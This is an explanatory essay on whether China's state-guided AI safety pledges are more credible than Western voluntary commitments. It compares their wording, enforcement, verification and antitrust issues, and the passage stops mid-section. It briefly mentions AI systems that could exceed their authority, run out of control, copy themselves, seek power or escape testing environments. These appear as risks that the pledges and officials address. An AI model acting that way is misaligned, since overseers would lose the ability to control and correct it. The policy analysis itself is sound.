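# Are China's state-guided AI safety commitments more credible than Western voluntary ones?

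## The Chinese and Western safety promises being compared

AI safety commitments are public promises by companies that build AI models. Signatories usually promise to test a model before they release it, protect it from attack and theft, and tell the public something about its risks. Seven American developers made the first well-known set at the White House in July 2023. Sixteen companies, eleven of them Western, agreed to a more demanding set at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. That December, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge that a research institute under China's industry ministry had drafted. Chinese bodies released an expanded version in July 2025 and two narrower pacts on AI agents in 2026.

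People who study these promises disagree about whether the Chinese or Western ones deserve more trust. Some think the party-state's backing strengthens the Chinese promises, because Beijing can punish companies that break them and can let rivals cooperate without fear of competition law. Others think the Chinese promises follow the state's priorities, above all control over what a model may tell its users, and that hardly anyone checks whether companies keep the rest. Much of this disagreement depends on who issued each promise and exactly what it says.

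### Who stands behind the Chinese pledges

The two most important state bodies are the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). MIIT is the central government department for industry and telecommunications. The CAC regulates online content and oversees generative AI services for the public, and it is also a Communist Party office under a second name. Both can write rules and enforce them against companies. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, count both among the government bodies that have shaped China's AI regulation.

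The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which drafted the 2024 pledge, is a state-run research institute. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) describes it as a leading think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). CAICT publishes studies, tests models and organises industry projects, but it is not a regulator and cannot fine a company or order a product off the market.

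The companies signed under the name of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), a consortium that works under MIIT's guidance. In practice, the alliance is hard to separate from CAICT. CAICT's post publishing CnAISDA's *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), the enlarged pledge, identifies CAICT as the alliance's secretariat and Yu Xiaohui as both president of CAICT and secretary-general of the AIIA. According to Singer, the alliance's working groups, under CAICT officials, wrote recommendations and a joint self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020 that became the foundation for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

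The 2025 version carries the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Its leaders present it abroad as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that Britain and the United States set up from 2023 to test advanced models. But Singer and colleagues found that it had no staff, research teams or budget of its own, a website only in English, and few signs that it would test models itself. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) lists the association's eight founding members: two universities, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, three state-backed laboratories and two government-affiliated think tanks, one of which is CAICT.

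CnAISDA's tie to the government is unclear. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, wrote that it had government support but didn't name the department. Singer and colleagues thought its sponsor might be the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planner. The head of an NDRC centre spoke at the Shanghai meeting where CAICT and its partners released the 2025 text, but this is only weak evidence of sponsorship.

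The bodies that issued the pledges cannot punish anyone. MIIT and the CAC can punish companies, but neither is named on the 2024 or 2025 text. It is fair to call the pledges "state-guided" because the guidance runs through an institute that belongs to a ministry, but calling them "state-enforced" would need separate evidence.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese titles of both pledges contain the word *anquan* (安全). English-speaking AI researchers tend to use "safety" for keeping a system from causing harm through accident, misuse or loss of control, and "security" for protecting a system or a country against attackers. Mandarin uses *anquan* for both, as in the Chinese terms for national security, food safety and data security.

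CAICT published the 2025 pledge in Chinese and English side by side, and the English version translates *anquan*, which can mean safety or security, in different ways. *Anquan* teams are "security and safety teams", infrastructure *anquan* is "infrastructure security", and the *anquan* and reliability of large models is "safety and reliability". The English title of the 2024 pledge has only "Safety", while the 2025 title has "Security and Safety". The Chinese phrase is the same in both years, but an English reader might conclude that the scope had widened.

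The institute's own writing shows that the drafters use *anquan* mainly in the sense of security. In the foreword to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a research report on governing AI *anquan*, the institute compares AI *anquan* with network *anquan* (cybersecurity) and data *anquan*, and explains that AI *anquan* is harder than these older kinds because the risks take more forms and the defences are still immature. Someone who comes to AI risk this way will naturally think first of intrusions and leaked data, while a Western safety researcher is more likely to start with a model that helps to build a weapon.

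*Anquan* also covers content security, which means keeping politically or socially forbidden material out of a model's output. Singer and colleagues report that China's 2023 regulation on generative AI requires providers to carry out "safety/security" evaluations, and that these concentrate on politically sensitive content. A company that runs thousands of questions about forbidden political topics can therefore accurately say in Chinese that it has done *anquan* testing. A pledge to do *anquan* testing does not, on its own, establish whether the company ever asked the model about pathogens.

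The same word also covers loss of human control and help with weapons, and Chinese scientists who work on those dangers use it routinely. Its ambiguity is therefore only a reason to check what a company tested.

Translation can also adapt a text to its audience. CnAISDA's English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name puts development first. At its launch in Paris in February 2025, it circulated a bilingual statement, which Singer and colleagues reprint. The English version calls for countries and scientists to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version mentions early warning about such systems but not thresholds, although both versions call for scientific consensus on red lines. The 2025 pledge has a smaller discrepancy. In English, self-discipline earns the trust of "the international community",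 but in Chinese it earns the trust of society.

### The 2024 pledge and its 2025 revision

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) has six points. The first commits each signatory to name a person responsible for *anquan* (safety or security), set up a specialised team, and manage risk from development through deployment. Signatories also promise to define "realistic" baselines for risk and to take "appropriate" measures when they release open-source models.

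In the second point, companies promise to have red teams, people who attack a model on purpose to find its weaknesses, test their models before releasing or updating them. For large models, the point emphasizes general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, health care, finance and law, all areas where a model might fail its customers. It does not mention weapons or cyberattacks.

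The third and fourth points would be familiar to any corporate IT department. The third commits companies to protecting their training data against poisoning (the planting of corrupted examples), encrypting business data, and preventing models from leaking trade secrets or users' files. The fourth commits them to regular penetration tests, in which they attack their own infrastructure, and to an emergency plan with named responsibilities and a review afterwards. The fifth point, on transparency, commits them to disclosing their governance measures and telling the public about a model's capabilities, limits and possible risks, for instance in model documentation or the terms of service.

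The sixth point comes closest to addressing what Western researchers call frontier risk, meaning severe harm from highly capable models, such as help with weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control. Signatories promise to do safety research, to assess "potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements" in applications such as AI agents and robots, and to share their findings. The point does not oblige them to act on those findings.

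In July 2025, CAICT, together with Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and others, released the enlarged version, the Commitments Framework (2025), at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to CAICT, it added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks. Under the new seventh point, on cooperation, companies take part in global dialogues on AI safety, share their experience of assessing and containing risk, and help with public education and skills training.

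The frontier wording was added to the sixth point, which now commits companies to strengthening their assessment of misuse "in frontier fields" and preventing misuse in high-risk scenarios. A commitment to prevent misuse goes further than a promise of research, but the point doesn't specify any fields or scenarios. "Frontier" also describes the areas in which people use AI, not the models themselves, so the phrase could mean robotics as easily as a dangerously capable model.

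The same edit removed the phrase about uncontrollable elements in agents and robots, which was the only hint in the 2024 text that a system might escape its operators' control. The rest of the first six points is almost word for word the same. It is unclear whether the drafters meant to drop loss of control or were just tidying a sentence, but the version that CAICT presented as stronger on frontier risk addresses misuse by people and does not mention loss of control.

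The party making the promises also changed between 2024 and 2025. In 2024, "we" meant the companies that signed. In 2025, the members of CnAISDA launched the text and adopted it as "our code of conduct", but none of the eight founding members is a commercial AI developer. CAICT wrote that it would work with the signatory companies to implement the framework through disclosure, testing and verification, so the companies are clearly meant to carry it out. Still, the 2025 wording is odd because it has a think tank and a university promising to red-team models that belong to other organizations.

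### Two pacts on AI agents

In 2026 Chinese industry bodies turned to AI agents, software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision and can operate other programs. On 13 July the Internet Society of China published a pact to standardise how agents collect, process and use personal data. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) names Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance's cloud arm Volcengine among the 31 first signatories. 凤凰网科技's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 连尚集团等31家企业为首批签署方* (2026) reports that CAICT's chief engineer, Wei Ran, said at the launch that the core of the pact is that companies should control risk at every stage, from collection through storage to processing. The pact deals with privacy and hardly addresses frontier risk.

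The second pact is broader. CAICT and nineteen other organisations, including Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu and Xiaomi, released it on 4 November 2026 at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) translates its name as the "Self-Discipline Convention on AI Agent Development". Four of its eight measures concern trust between agents, protection against attacks and faults, governance, and users' rights. The other four are industrial policy, covering common infrastructure, interoperability, wider use of agents across the economy, and inclusive access to the technology.

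The passage on protection is more concrete than anything in the 2024 or 2025 pledges. The Singapore newspaper 联合早报's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026) reports that signatories are to set up risk assessment, monitoring of running agents, controls on behaviour, and circuit breakers that trip when something abnormal happens. These measures are meant to guard against agents that exceed their authority, leak private data or run out of control, whether through technical defects or outside attack. Users keep the final say over important matters. Loss of control, which fell out of the pledge in 2025, is back in a Chinese industry text, though at the scale of an assistant misbehaving on a phone or in an office.

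The convention is also more closely tied to the state than the earlier pledges. CAICT described it as carrying out the task of "strengthening industry self-discipline" in the government's guidelines on agents, according to IT之家's *华为、阿里、腾讯、小米、百度、火山引擎等 20 家单位共同起草发布《智能体发展自律公约》*. The CAC, the NDRC and MIIT had jointly issued those guidelines, according to *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. The founders make only modest promises about compliance. In the announcement relayed by 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026), they say they will take the lead in keeping the convention and accept oversight by industry organisations and the public, but they mention no penalty.

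In China, a "self-discipline" (*zilü*) pact is not always one that companies are free to ignore. Large online platforms recently wrote one, under the CAC's guidance, on information that harms businesses. They agreed to remove false reports about companies, keep AI-generated negative stories about companies out of their topic rankings, and hide public quarrels between entrepreneurs. A CAC official then announced that the regulator would step up its supervision of the platforms to make sure the pact took effect, according to 經濟通's *《中國監管》網信辦：網站平台要主動清除涉企業家不實信息，不得現「口水戰」*. That makes the pact close to an instruction. CAICT's statements about the AI pledges contain nothing as blunt, and the one pact that the regulator said it would supervise is about content.

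### The Seoul and White House texts beside the Chinese ones

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House, and other companies joined later. The companies agreed to have insiders and outsiders red-team their models, with attention to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and a model's ability to copy itself, and to share information on risks with governments and each other. They agreed to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They also agreed to label AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what each major model can and cannot do, research risks to society, and work on society's largest problems.

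The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), known as the Seoul commitments, repeats nearly all of that list in one paragraph of "current best practices". It also adds a procedure for deciding when to halt work on a model. Each signatory sets thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless the company reduces it, and describes how it will keep risk below them. It develops and deploys a model further only if it judges that the remaining risk stays below the thresholds. If no safeguard can achieve that, it does not develop or deploy the model at all. It publishes all this in a safety framework, a document that explains which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The deadline for the framework was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

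"Western" is a loose label for this group. The first sixteen signatories included two Korean companies, two Emirati organisations and one Chinese developer, Zhipu. Two more Chinese developers, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed around the Paris summit, as Singer and colleagues note. All three Chinese developers also signed the AI Safety Commitments (2024), so they have made both kinds of promise.

| | White House (2023) | Seoul commitments (2024) | Chinese pledges (2024 and 2025) |
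|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | By insiders and outsiders, for weapons, cyberattacks, self-copying and bias | By insiders and outsiders, for "severe and novel threats" | Before release or update, with emphasis on reliability in sectors such as health care and finance |
| Risk thresholds | None | Yes, with examples of intolerable risk | Company sets its own "baselines"; nothing follows from crossing one |
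| Published safety framework | None, but public reports on major models | Yes, by February 2025 | None, but general disclosure of measures and limits |
| Outside testing | External red-teaming, rewards for reporting flaws | External red-teaming; other outside evaluation "as appropriate" | None |
| No development or deployment if risk stays too high | None | Yes | None |
| Sanction for a breach | None | None | None |

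Three of the Seoul clauses have no real Chinese counterpart: the threshold that triggers a duty, the published framework, and the promise to stop. The Chinese wording also omits outside testing, although CAICT's stated plan to test and verify may partly fill that gap in practice. Singer and Concordia AI both noticed the difference over thresholds early on. Singer's explanation is that Beijing wants AI to lift the economy and, after its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic years, wants to avoid red lines because they would look like overregulation.

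The gap is still odd, because CnAISDA's founders said in Paris in February 2025 that they wanted scientists and governments to agree on red lines for dangerous AI. In July they launched a code for Chinese companies with no red line in it. The drafters may have thought red lines were a matter for governments. The circuit breaker in the Wuzhen convention is the nearest Chinese equivalent to a stop, but it halts an agent that is already running. The Seoul commitments concern an earlier decision, when a company must choose whether to go on with a finished or half-finished model.

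The Chinese pledges are more comprehensive in other areas. Singer points to their requirements on data and infrastructure, and to their clause on open source. The clause matters because several leading Chinese developers publish open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify. Safeguards that a company builds into its own service do not apply to copies run elsewhere. The clause's promise of "appropriate" measures is weak, but the Seoul commitments do not address the problem at all.

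The Seoul wording is also looser than the table suggests. Each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether it has stayed below them. Companies may change their approach if they publish their reasons. They may withhold information if releasing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They also promise to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics or civil society take part in assessing risk, so a company that involves no outsiders could comply by saying so.

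None of the four texts includes sanctions. The White House and Seoul commitments provide for no fine, expulsion or even formal complaint against a company that ignores them. The Chinese signatories accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", but no particular body is given responsibility for it. Concordia AI noted that the 2024 pledge lacks binding enforcement, but took CAICT's request for progress reports from the signatories as a sign of serious intent. Any punishment for a breach on either side would have to come from a regulator with other powers, a customer, a court or the press.

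### What would make a promise credible

A commitment is credible if others have reason to expect the promiser to keep it even when that means giving something up. The idea comes from the study of bargaining and deterrence, where a threat or promise has little effect if everyone can see that its maker would be better off backing down. For AI pledges, it helps to divide credibility into three questions.

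For a comparison across borders, the promises that matter most are those about frontier risk, because a pandemic or a runaway cyberattack would not stay in the country where the model came from. A Chinese official might reasonably answer that fraud and leaked personal data hurt far more people today, and the Chinese texts do deal with those. But a foreign government deciding whether to rely on a Chinese developer's word has little at stake in the privacy of that developer's users. On wording alone, the Seoul commitments are stronger on frontier risk. Their stated subject is severe risks, while the Commitments Framework (2025) covers frontier risk in part of one of its seven points.

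One test of a safety promise is whether the company will keep it when that is expensive. Appointing a head of safety costs a salary, while holding back a finished model as a competitor releases one could lose a company its market. The Chinese pledges contain few expensive promises, so even perfect compliance would be little evidence of how a signatory would behave under pressure. The Seoul commitments contain one very expensive promise, but the text sets no penalty for breaking it. Fear of a regulator could hold a company to its word, and so could concern for its reputation with customers and staff. Determining which of these actually operates in China and in the West requires evidence of how companies behave, which the documents don't provide.

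Others have no reason to rely on a promise that nobody can check, even if the company making it is sincere. Verification means a check by someone other than the party that made the promise, and it requires wording precise enough to show when the promise has been broken. The Seoul commitments reflect this by stating that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." A "realistic" baseline that a company sets for itself and need not publish fails that test, because no outsider could show that the company had crossed it.

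A promise can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. A regulator backs the platforms' pact on business news, and anyone can check compliance by opening the apps, but the pact has no bearing on frontier risk. A developer might honour a strict limit on biological capabilities without giving outsiders any way to verify it.

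## The arguments for and against, and who makes them

Some people think the party-state's backing strengthens the Chinese promises, and others think it adds little. A third group thinks the answer varies from risk to risk, and that neither the Chinese nor the Western promises count for much on frontier risk. Most people in all three groups write about Chinese AI regulation as a whole rather than about the pledges directly, and their view of the pledges follows from that.

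### The case for state backing

The argument runs as follows:

1. A company is more likely to keep a promise if someone can punish it for breaking it.
2. The Chinese state can stop a company from launching a product, and companies know this.
3. The state can bring competitors together to agree on safety measures, which American companies may hesitate to do for fear of competition law.
4. The Chinese pledges come from an institute under a ministry, so companies will assume that the state's power stands behind them.

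If all four hold, a Chinese pledge deserves more trust than a Western one with only the company's good name behind it.

The idea that punishment makes promises believable goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people make threats and promises believable by giving up the freedom to back out. One of his examples is the "right" to be sued, without which a company would struggle to borrow money because lenders could not force it to repay. Similarly, a developer that a regulator can shut down can make promises that nobody would believe from a developer answerable to no one.

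There is good evidence that the Chinese state can stop a launch. In 2023 Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, and released several major products once the rules took effect that August, according to a 2026 Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Companies usually delay a finished product while competitors abroad win users only if they expect trouble for releasing it.

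Brian Tse comes closest to defending this view in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* (2025). Tse founded Concordia AI, the research group whose newsletter covered the launch of the 2025 pledge. He points out that regulators require safety assessments before deployment and had recently removed over 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market. He also notes that the national emergency plan now lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. He is arguing against Americans who think China ignores safety, and nearly all his evidence concerns regulation, which companies must obey. This evidence supports the claim that the state has power over companies much better than the claim that this power backs the pledges.

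Other writers make parts of the same case. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, says China differs fundamentally from the United States in that many Chinese safeguards don't depend on companies' voluntary commitments. A column in the Taipei Times (2024) argues that autocracy makes strict rules much easier to impose. In *Progressive AI regulation* (2026), the Chinese legal scholar Zhang Linghan sees rapid, targeted responses to concrete problems as China's strength. Chinese state media prefer to emphasize balance. The Global Times, for example, attributes China's confidence in AI partly to an "institutional guarantee that coordinates development and security".

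A more ambitious version of the argument is that the state could use its existing powers to enforce AI safety. An article in Tech Policy Press, *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle*, says China's review of AI-generated content before launch could easily be adapted to restrict models for safety reasons. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* says the government already has the tools to make Chinese companies write safety frameworks, the documents called for in the Seoul commitments. On this view, companies can treat a pledge as a warning of future rules. The self-discipline pledge that CAICT officials helped write in 2019 and 2020 influenced later regulation, so a company might sensibly start complying early.

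But the fact that the state could use a power to address frontier risk doesn't mean that it does. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a proposal to Beijing, bases its case partly on the fact that no leading Chinese company had published a safety policy. Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA lets China take part in international discussions without imposing binding frontier safety requirements on its own developers.

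The antitrust claim has even less support, since nobody seems to have argued in print that the Chinese pledges are more credible because their signatories have less to fear from competition law. If they do have less to fear, an agreement would be easier to reach, but whether companies kept to it would still depend on the consequences of breaking it.

### The case that it adds little, or does harm

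Sceptics reason differently:

1. Chinese companies promise mainly what the state already requires of them, above all content security, so the pledge changes little.
2. Nobody independent of the companies and the state checks the rest.
3. The state can drop a goal when its priorities change, and no court or parliament can stop it.

They conclude that the state's backing does little to make promises about frontier risk more credible. It may even do harm, because a company can look bound by its promises when it isn't, or because the state may want a model released sooner than is safe.

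Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, made the fullest version of this case in 2025. He was answering Western writers who saw Chinese and Western thinking converge. Singer had found a "surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading developers in both countries, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us."

Colville's main evidence is a set of standards that the CAC released in March 2025. They require developers to guard against 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, listed first. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the AI Safety Commitments (2024) contributed to the standards. Colville infers that the pledge's language about safety and security probably describes "a Party-led initiative that puts political security first".

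He then asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's work on ethnic traditions. Alibaba's model recommended some, mixed with official messaging. On Taiwan, Zhipu's model denied that a democratization process existed.

These results are good evidence that the state controls content, but weaker evidence about what the pledge means. A company can help write a content standard and also test whether its models will help with weapons. Colville accepts that companies have their own internal benchmarks, which vary. His chatbot tests also give some support to the other side, because they show how thoroughly companies comply when officials care about the outcome.

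The Standard reports that China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has advocated. The Chinese system relies instead on developers' legal duties, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. Chinese officials may learn a good deal from these, but foreigners learn much less. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that if Chinese officials say they are testing for a risk, their American counterparts "can't just take their word for it." He still thinks talks are worthwhile. In his experience, they often make clear whether the other side has thought hard about a risk.

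The worry that the state will drop a goal resembles an older argument about kings and their creditors. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), the economic historian Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast argued that England's Stuart kings struggled to borrow because they could change a loan's terms after promising to repay it, and nobody could stop them. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled the government's finances and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to almost £17 million in 1697, because lenders now expected repayment. Later historians have questioned how much of this growth the constitutional change explains, but it is widely accepted that rulers can gain credibility by losing the power to break their word.

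China's leaders have kept that power. They can punish almost any company, but no one can compel them to. In one way the comparison overstates the pledges' credibility, because the Stuart kings had at least promised to repay their lenders, while the Chinese government has never promised to punish companies that break the AI pledges.

In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) gives reasons to expect leniency. The Chinese government makes AI policy, but it also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. Zhang argues that these interests leave it without a strong commitment to strict regulation. China's weak economy and American limits on chip exports gave it further reasons to be lenient. Regulators answer to the leadership, and courts follow central policy. She cites a saying among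 lawyers that politics, rather than law, settles the big cases.

Zhang concluded that China combined strict control of information with rules that were otherwise friendly to industry. Her evidence ends in early 2024, and the claim that the other rules are friendly to industry is now dated. Sheehan reports that regulators have since used tools first built for information control to require labels on AI-generated content, impose strict rules on companion chatbots and begin work on safeguards for agents.

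Chinese policy has also changed direction before. *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech* (The Decoder) summarises Zhang's account, in which Beijing regulates technology companies loosely, then suddenly strictly, then loosely again. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes AI policy since 2017 as a cycle between control and growth that depends on how China sees its technology and its economy. It isn't obvious how this cycle affects companies' promises. Some companies might behave well in a relaxed phase because they remember the last crackdown, while others might rush to build their position before the next one.

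Zhang's work also suggests a way to judge how credible a Chinese official text is. Passing a law requires rival ministries and other powerful groups to agree, so a law is better evidence of what the leadership wants than an ordinary policy statement. She notes that American negotiators in the trade war of 2018 to 2020 considered changes to China's national laws more credible for this reason. By the same logic, a pledge drafted by one institute under one ministry is weak evidence. A mandatory national standard on AI agent safety, which The Standard reports China has begun to draft, would be stronger.

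The sceptics' most serious argument is that the state may work against safety, because a government that wants growth might prefer to see a dangerous model released even if the company wanted to hold it back. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development in a September 2026 essay, China's commerce ministry rejected the essay (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). In December, Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "Development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

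Both were responding to American proposals, and Amodei's essay also asked Washington not to sell powerful chips to China, which Beijing would not have welcomed. Refusing to slow the whole field does not mean letting a company skip a test for weapons risks, and Gao wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy. Still, a company that chose on its own to hold back a finished model could not count on the government's support.

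### The case that it depends on the risk

The third view takes something from each of the others:

1. A state enforces the rules it cares about and tends to neglect the rest.
2. The Chinese state cares more about content than about frontier risk.
3. Western developers have little to fear from their governments if they break a voluntary promise on frontier risk, so what holds them to it is mostly their reputation.
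4. Promises on frontier risk can be very expensive to keep, and reputation alone is too weak for that.

On this view, Chinese companies' promises are highly credible on content, but neither side's promises are credible enough on frontier risk.

No one seems to have set out this whole argument either, but Singer and his colleagues come close. In AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, they describe compliance with the Seoul commitments as patchy worldwide, including among Chinese signatories, and say Beijing treats frontier safety as secondary to economic growth. They still see real progress in the spread of testing methods from British and American institutions to Chinese ones. A September 2026 column that Jewish World Review reposted criticises both sides more bluntly. Its author thinks that Silicon Valley should tone down its warnings if it doesn't intend to act on them, and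 that Beijing should demand more of its own industry before helping to set global rules.

The best-known evidence on voluntary promises comes from the chemical industry. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied Responsible Care, a code of conduct that the American industry's trade association adopted after a gas leak in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984. The association required its members to adopt the code but had no real penalty for those that ignored it. King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, using the emissions that plants had to report to the US government. Companies that polluted more were more likely to take part, and members then improved more slowly than non-members.

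King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from an industry code's reputation while leaving the work to others. The chemical companies' reported emissions were public, so secrecy doesn't explain the code's failure. AI developers have no comparable duty to report the dangers of every model in a standard form, so a broken promise on frontier risk is harder to detect than factory pollution. Their promises may be more credible in one respect, because the reputations of a few famous companies are easier to damage than those of hundreds of chemical plants.

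The American government does not appear more willing to enforce AI safety commitments than the Chinese government. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that AI companies can regulate themselves. The Chinese experts in the article regard both sides of the American debate over slowing down as attempts to contain China. If they are right, Western offers of restraint reflect rivalry more than concern for safety, but the article appeared in a state newspaper with an obvious interest in that interpretation.

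American companies do face private lawsuits, which no official has to approve. Zhang points out that the US has many active plaintiffs' lawyers, and that lawsuits over copyright, privacy, defamation and discrimination were already affecting these companies in 2024. The threat of copyright suits had led some to pay for content. But lawsuits usually follow an injury, so a developer that skips a test for biological weapons is unlikely to be sued unless someone is harmed.

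A supporter of state backing could answer that Chinese officials are paying more attention to frontier risk. According to The Standard, a safety framework issued under the CAC's guidance in 2024 included a scenario in which AI seeks power and competes with humans for control, and the 2025 version added preventing loss of control as a principle. In September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about models that escape their testing environments and attack real systems. Tse told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and prioritise them. But priorities matter here because they determine which breaches a regulator looks for.

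Zhang expects the Chinese government to respond decisively once an AI danger becomes clear, but fears this could be too late. She sees the same pattern of slow reaction followed by forceful measures in China's handling of Covid-19 and its 2021 energy crisis. Zhang Linghan describes something similar as a strength, since regulators step in when a technology starts to cause tangible social concerns. This approach works reasonably well for deepfakes, where the first cases are bad but survivable, but it is much less reassuring for a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

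### What a company stands to lose

A simple formula shows what the disagreement is about. Suppose that keeping a promise costs a company *c*, in money or lost market share. A company that cares only about its own interests keeps the promise if

*c* < *d* × *w* × *L*

where *d* is the chance that someone detects a breach, *w* is the chance that whoever detects it chooses to punish it, and *L* is what the company loses if they do. The right-hand side is the company's expected loss from breaking its word. The numbers below are invented and only illustrate the logic. In each row, keeping the promise costs 10.

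| Promise | *d* | *w* | *L* | Expected loss | Does the company keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese content rules | 0.5 | 1.0 | 100 | 50 | Yes |
| Chinese promise on frontier risk | 0.2 | 0.1 | 100 | 2 | No |
| Western promise, reputation alone | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20 | 8 | No |
| The same Western promise with a statute behind it | 0.5 | 0.8 | 50 | 20 | Yes |

The Chinese state is equally powerful in the first two rows, where *L* is 100. The expected loss falls from 50 in the first row to 2 in the second because officials are less likely to find a breach of the frontier promise (*d*) and much less likely to punish it (*w*). People who trust state backing tend to focus on *L*, while sceptics focus on *d* and *w*.

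In this example, the credibility of the Chinese frontier promise depends more on the state's willingness to punish breaches than on its ability to detect them. Even if officials found every breach, the company's expected loss would be 1.0 × 0.1 × 100 = 10, which only equals the cost of keeping the promise. If the chance of detection stayed at 0.2, the company would keep its promise once officials were willing to punish more than half of the breaches they found.

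Whether a company keeps a promise also depends on what the promise costs. A Western company with only its reputation at stake would keep one that cost 5, such as publishing a report, but even the statute in the table would be too weak to make it hold back a finished model at a cost of 30. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026), the economist Martin Chorzempa says that Chinese developers think they can piggyback on American work on alignment and security. If they can, some safety measures will cost them less than they cost the Americans who developed them. But a developer waiting for someone else's solution may do little testing of its own.

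The formula leaves out managers and engineers who would keep a promise because they believe in it. It treats *d* and *w* as separate, although a regulator with little interest in a risk will probably not look for it. Vague wording, such as the Chinese pledges' "realistic" baselines, also lowers *d*. The formula also counts only one punisher at a time. Zhang notes that Chinese companies must meet foreign standards when they expand abroad, so a company that breaks a promise could lose customers overseas even if Beijing does nothing.

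### Where the disagreement lies

The main disagreement is over whether state power makes a safety commitment credible before the state has used that power to enforce that kind of commitment. Supporters of state backing can point to 2023, when companies waited for the CAC's rules before launching. Sceptics can reply that those rules were mainly about content, so the delay shows only that companies fear the state on issues where it already has strong views. The supporters' case would be much stronger if Chinese officials stopped a model because it could help with weapons or escape control, with no political content involved. If officials knowingly let a major developer launch a model without testing for those risks, the sceptics' case would be stronger.

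The two sides also expect different things from Chinese policy. If the coming standard on agents includes demanding tests and real penalties, *w* will rise for at least some of the risks that matter most abroad. Anyone who expects China to keep cycling between control and growth will want to see whether officials still enforce the standard when the economy is weak or an American competitor pulls ahead.

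Another disagreement is about who needs to be convinced. A Chinese regulator could check a company thoroughly and punish it, all in private. The company would then have good reason to keep its promises, but a foreign government would have no way to know. Private enforcement could satisfy someone asking whether Chinese companies will behave safely, but not someone deciding whether to relax a safety rule at home because China has a similar one.

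Colville also differs from the others in counting the power to shape what people read and believe among the catastrophic risks of AI. On this view, a Chinese company that keeps its promises on content security adds to the danger. Most people in this debate treat content security as a separate matter that distracts from frontier risk.

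## Whether state guidance removes the antitrust obstacle

One argument for state backing is that Beijing can bring competing developers together to agree on safety measures, while American companies hesitate to do so for fear of antitrust law. This gives the Chinese pledges an advantage only if official guidance protects companies from China's own antitrust law and the companies use that protection to do something their Western rivals cannot.

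### Why competition law can catch a safety agreement

Competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to do things that competition would otherwise prevent, such as raising prices or selling less. If every seller holds back a product, customers can't buy it elsewhere. A joint promise by AI developers to slow down, delay a release or withhold a capability looks much like a cartel's agreement to cut production, even if they want to prevent a disaster.

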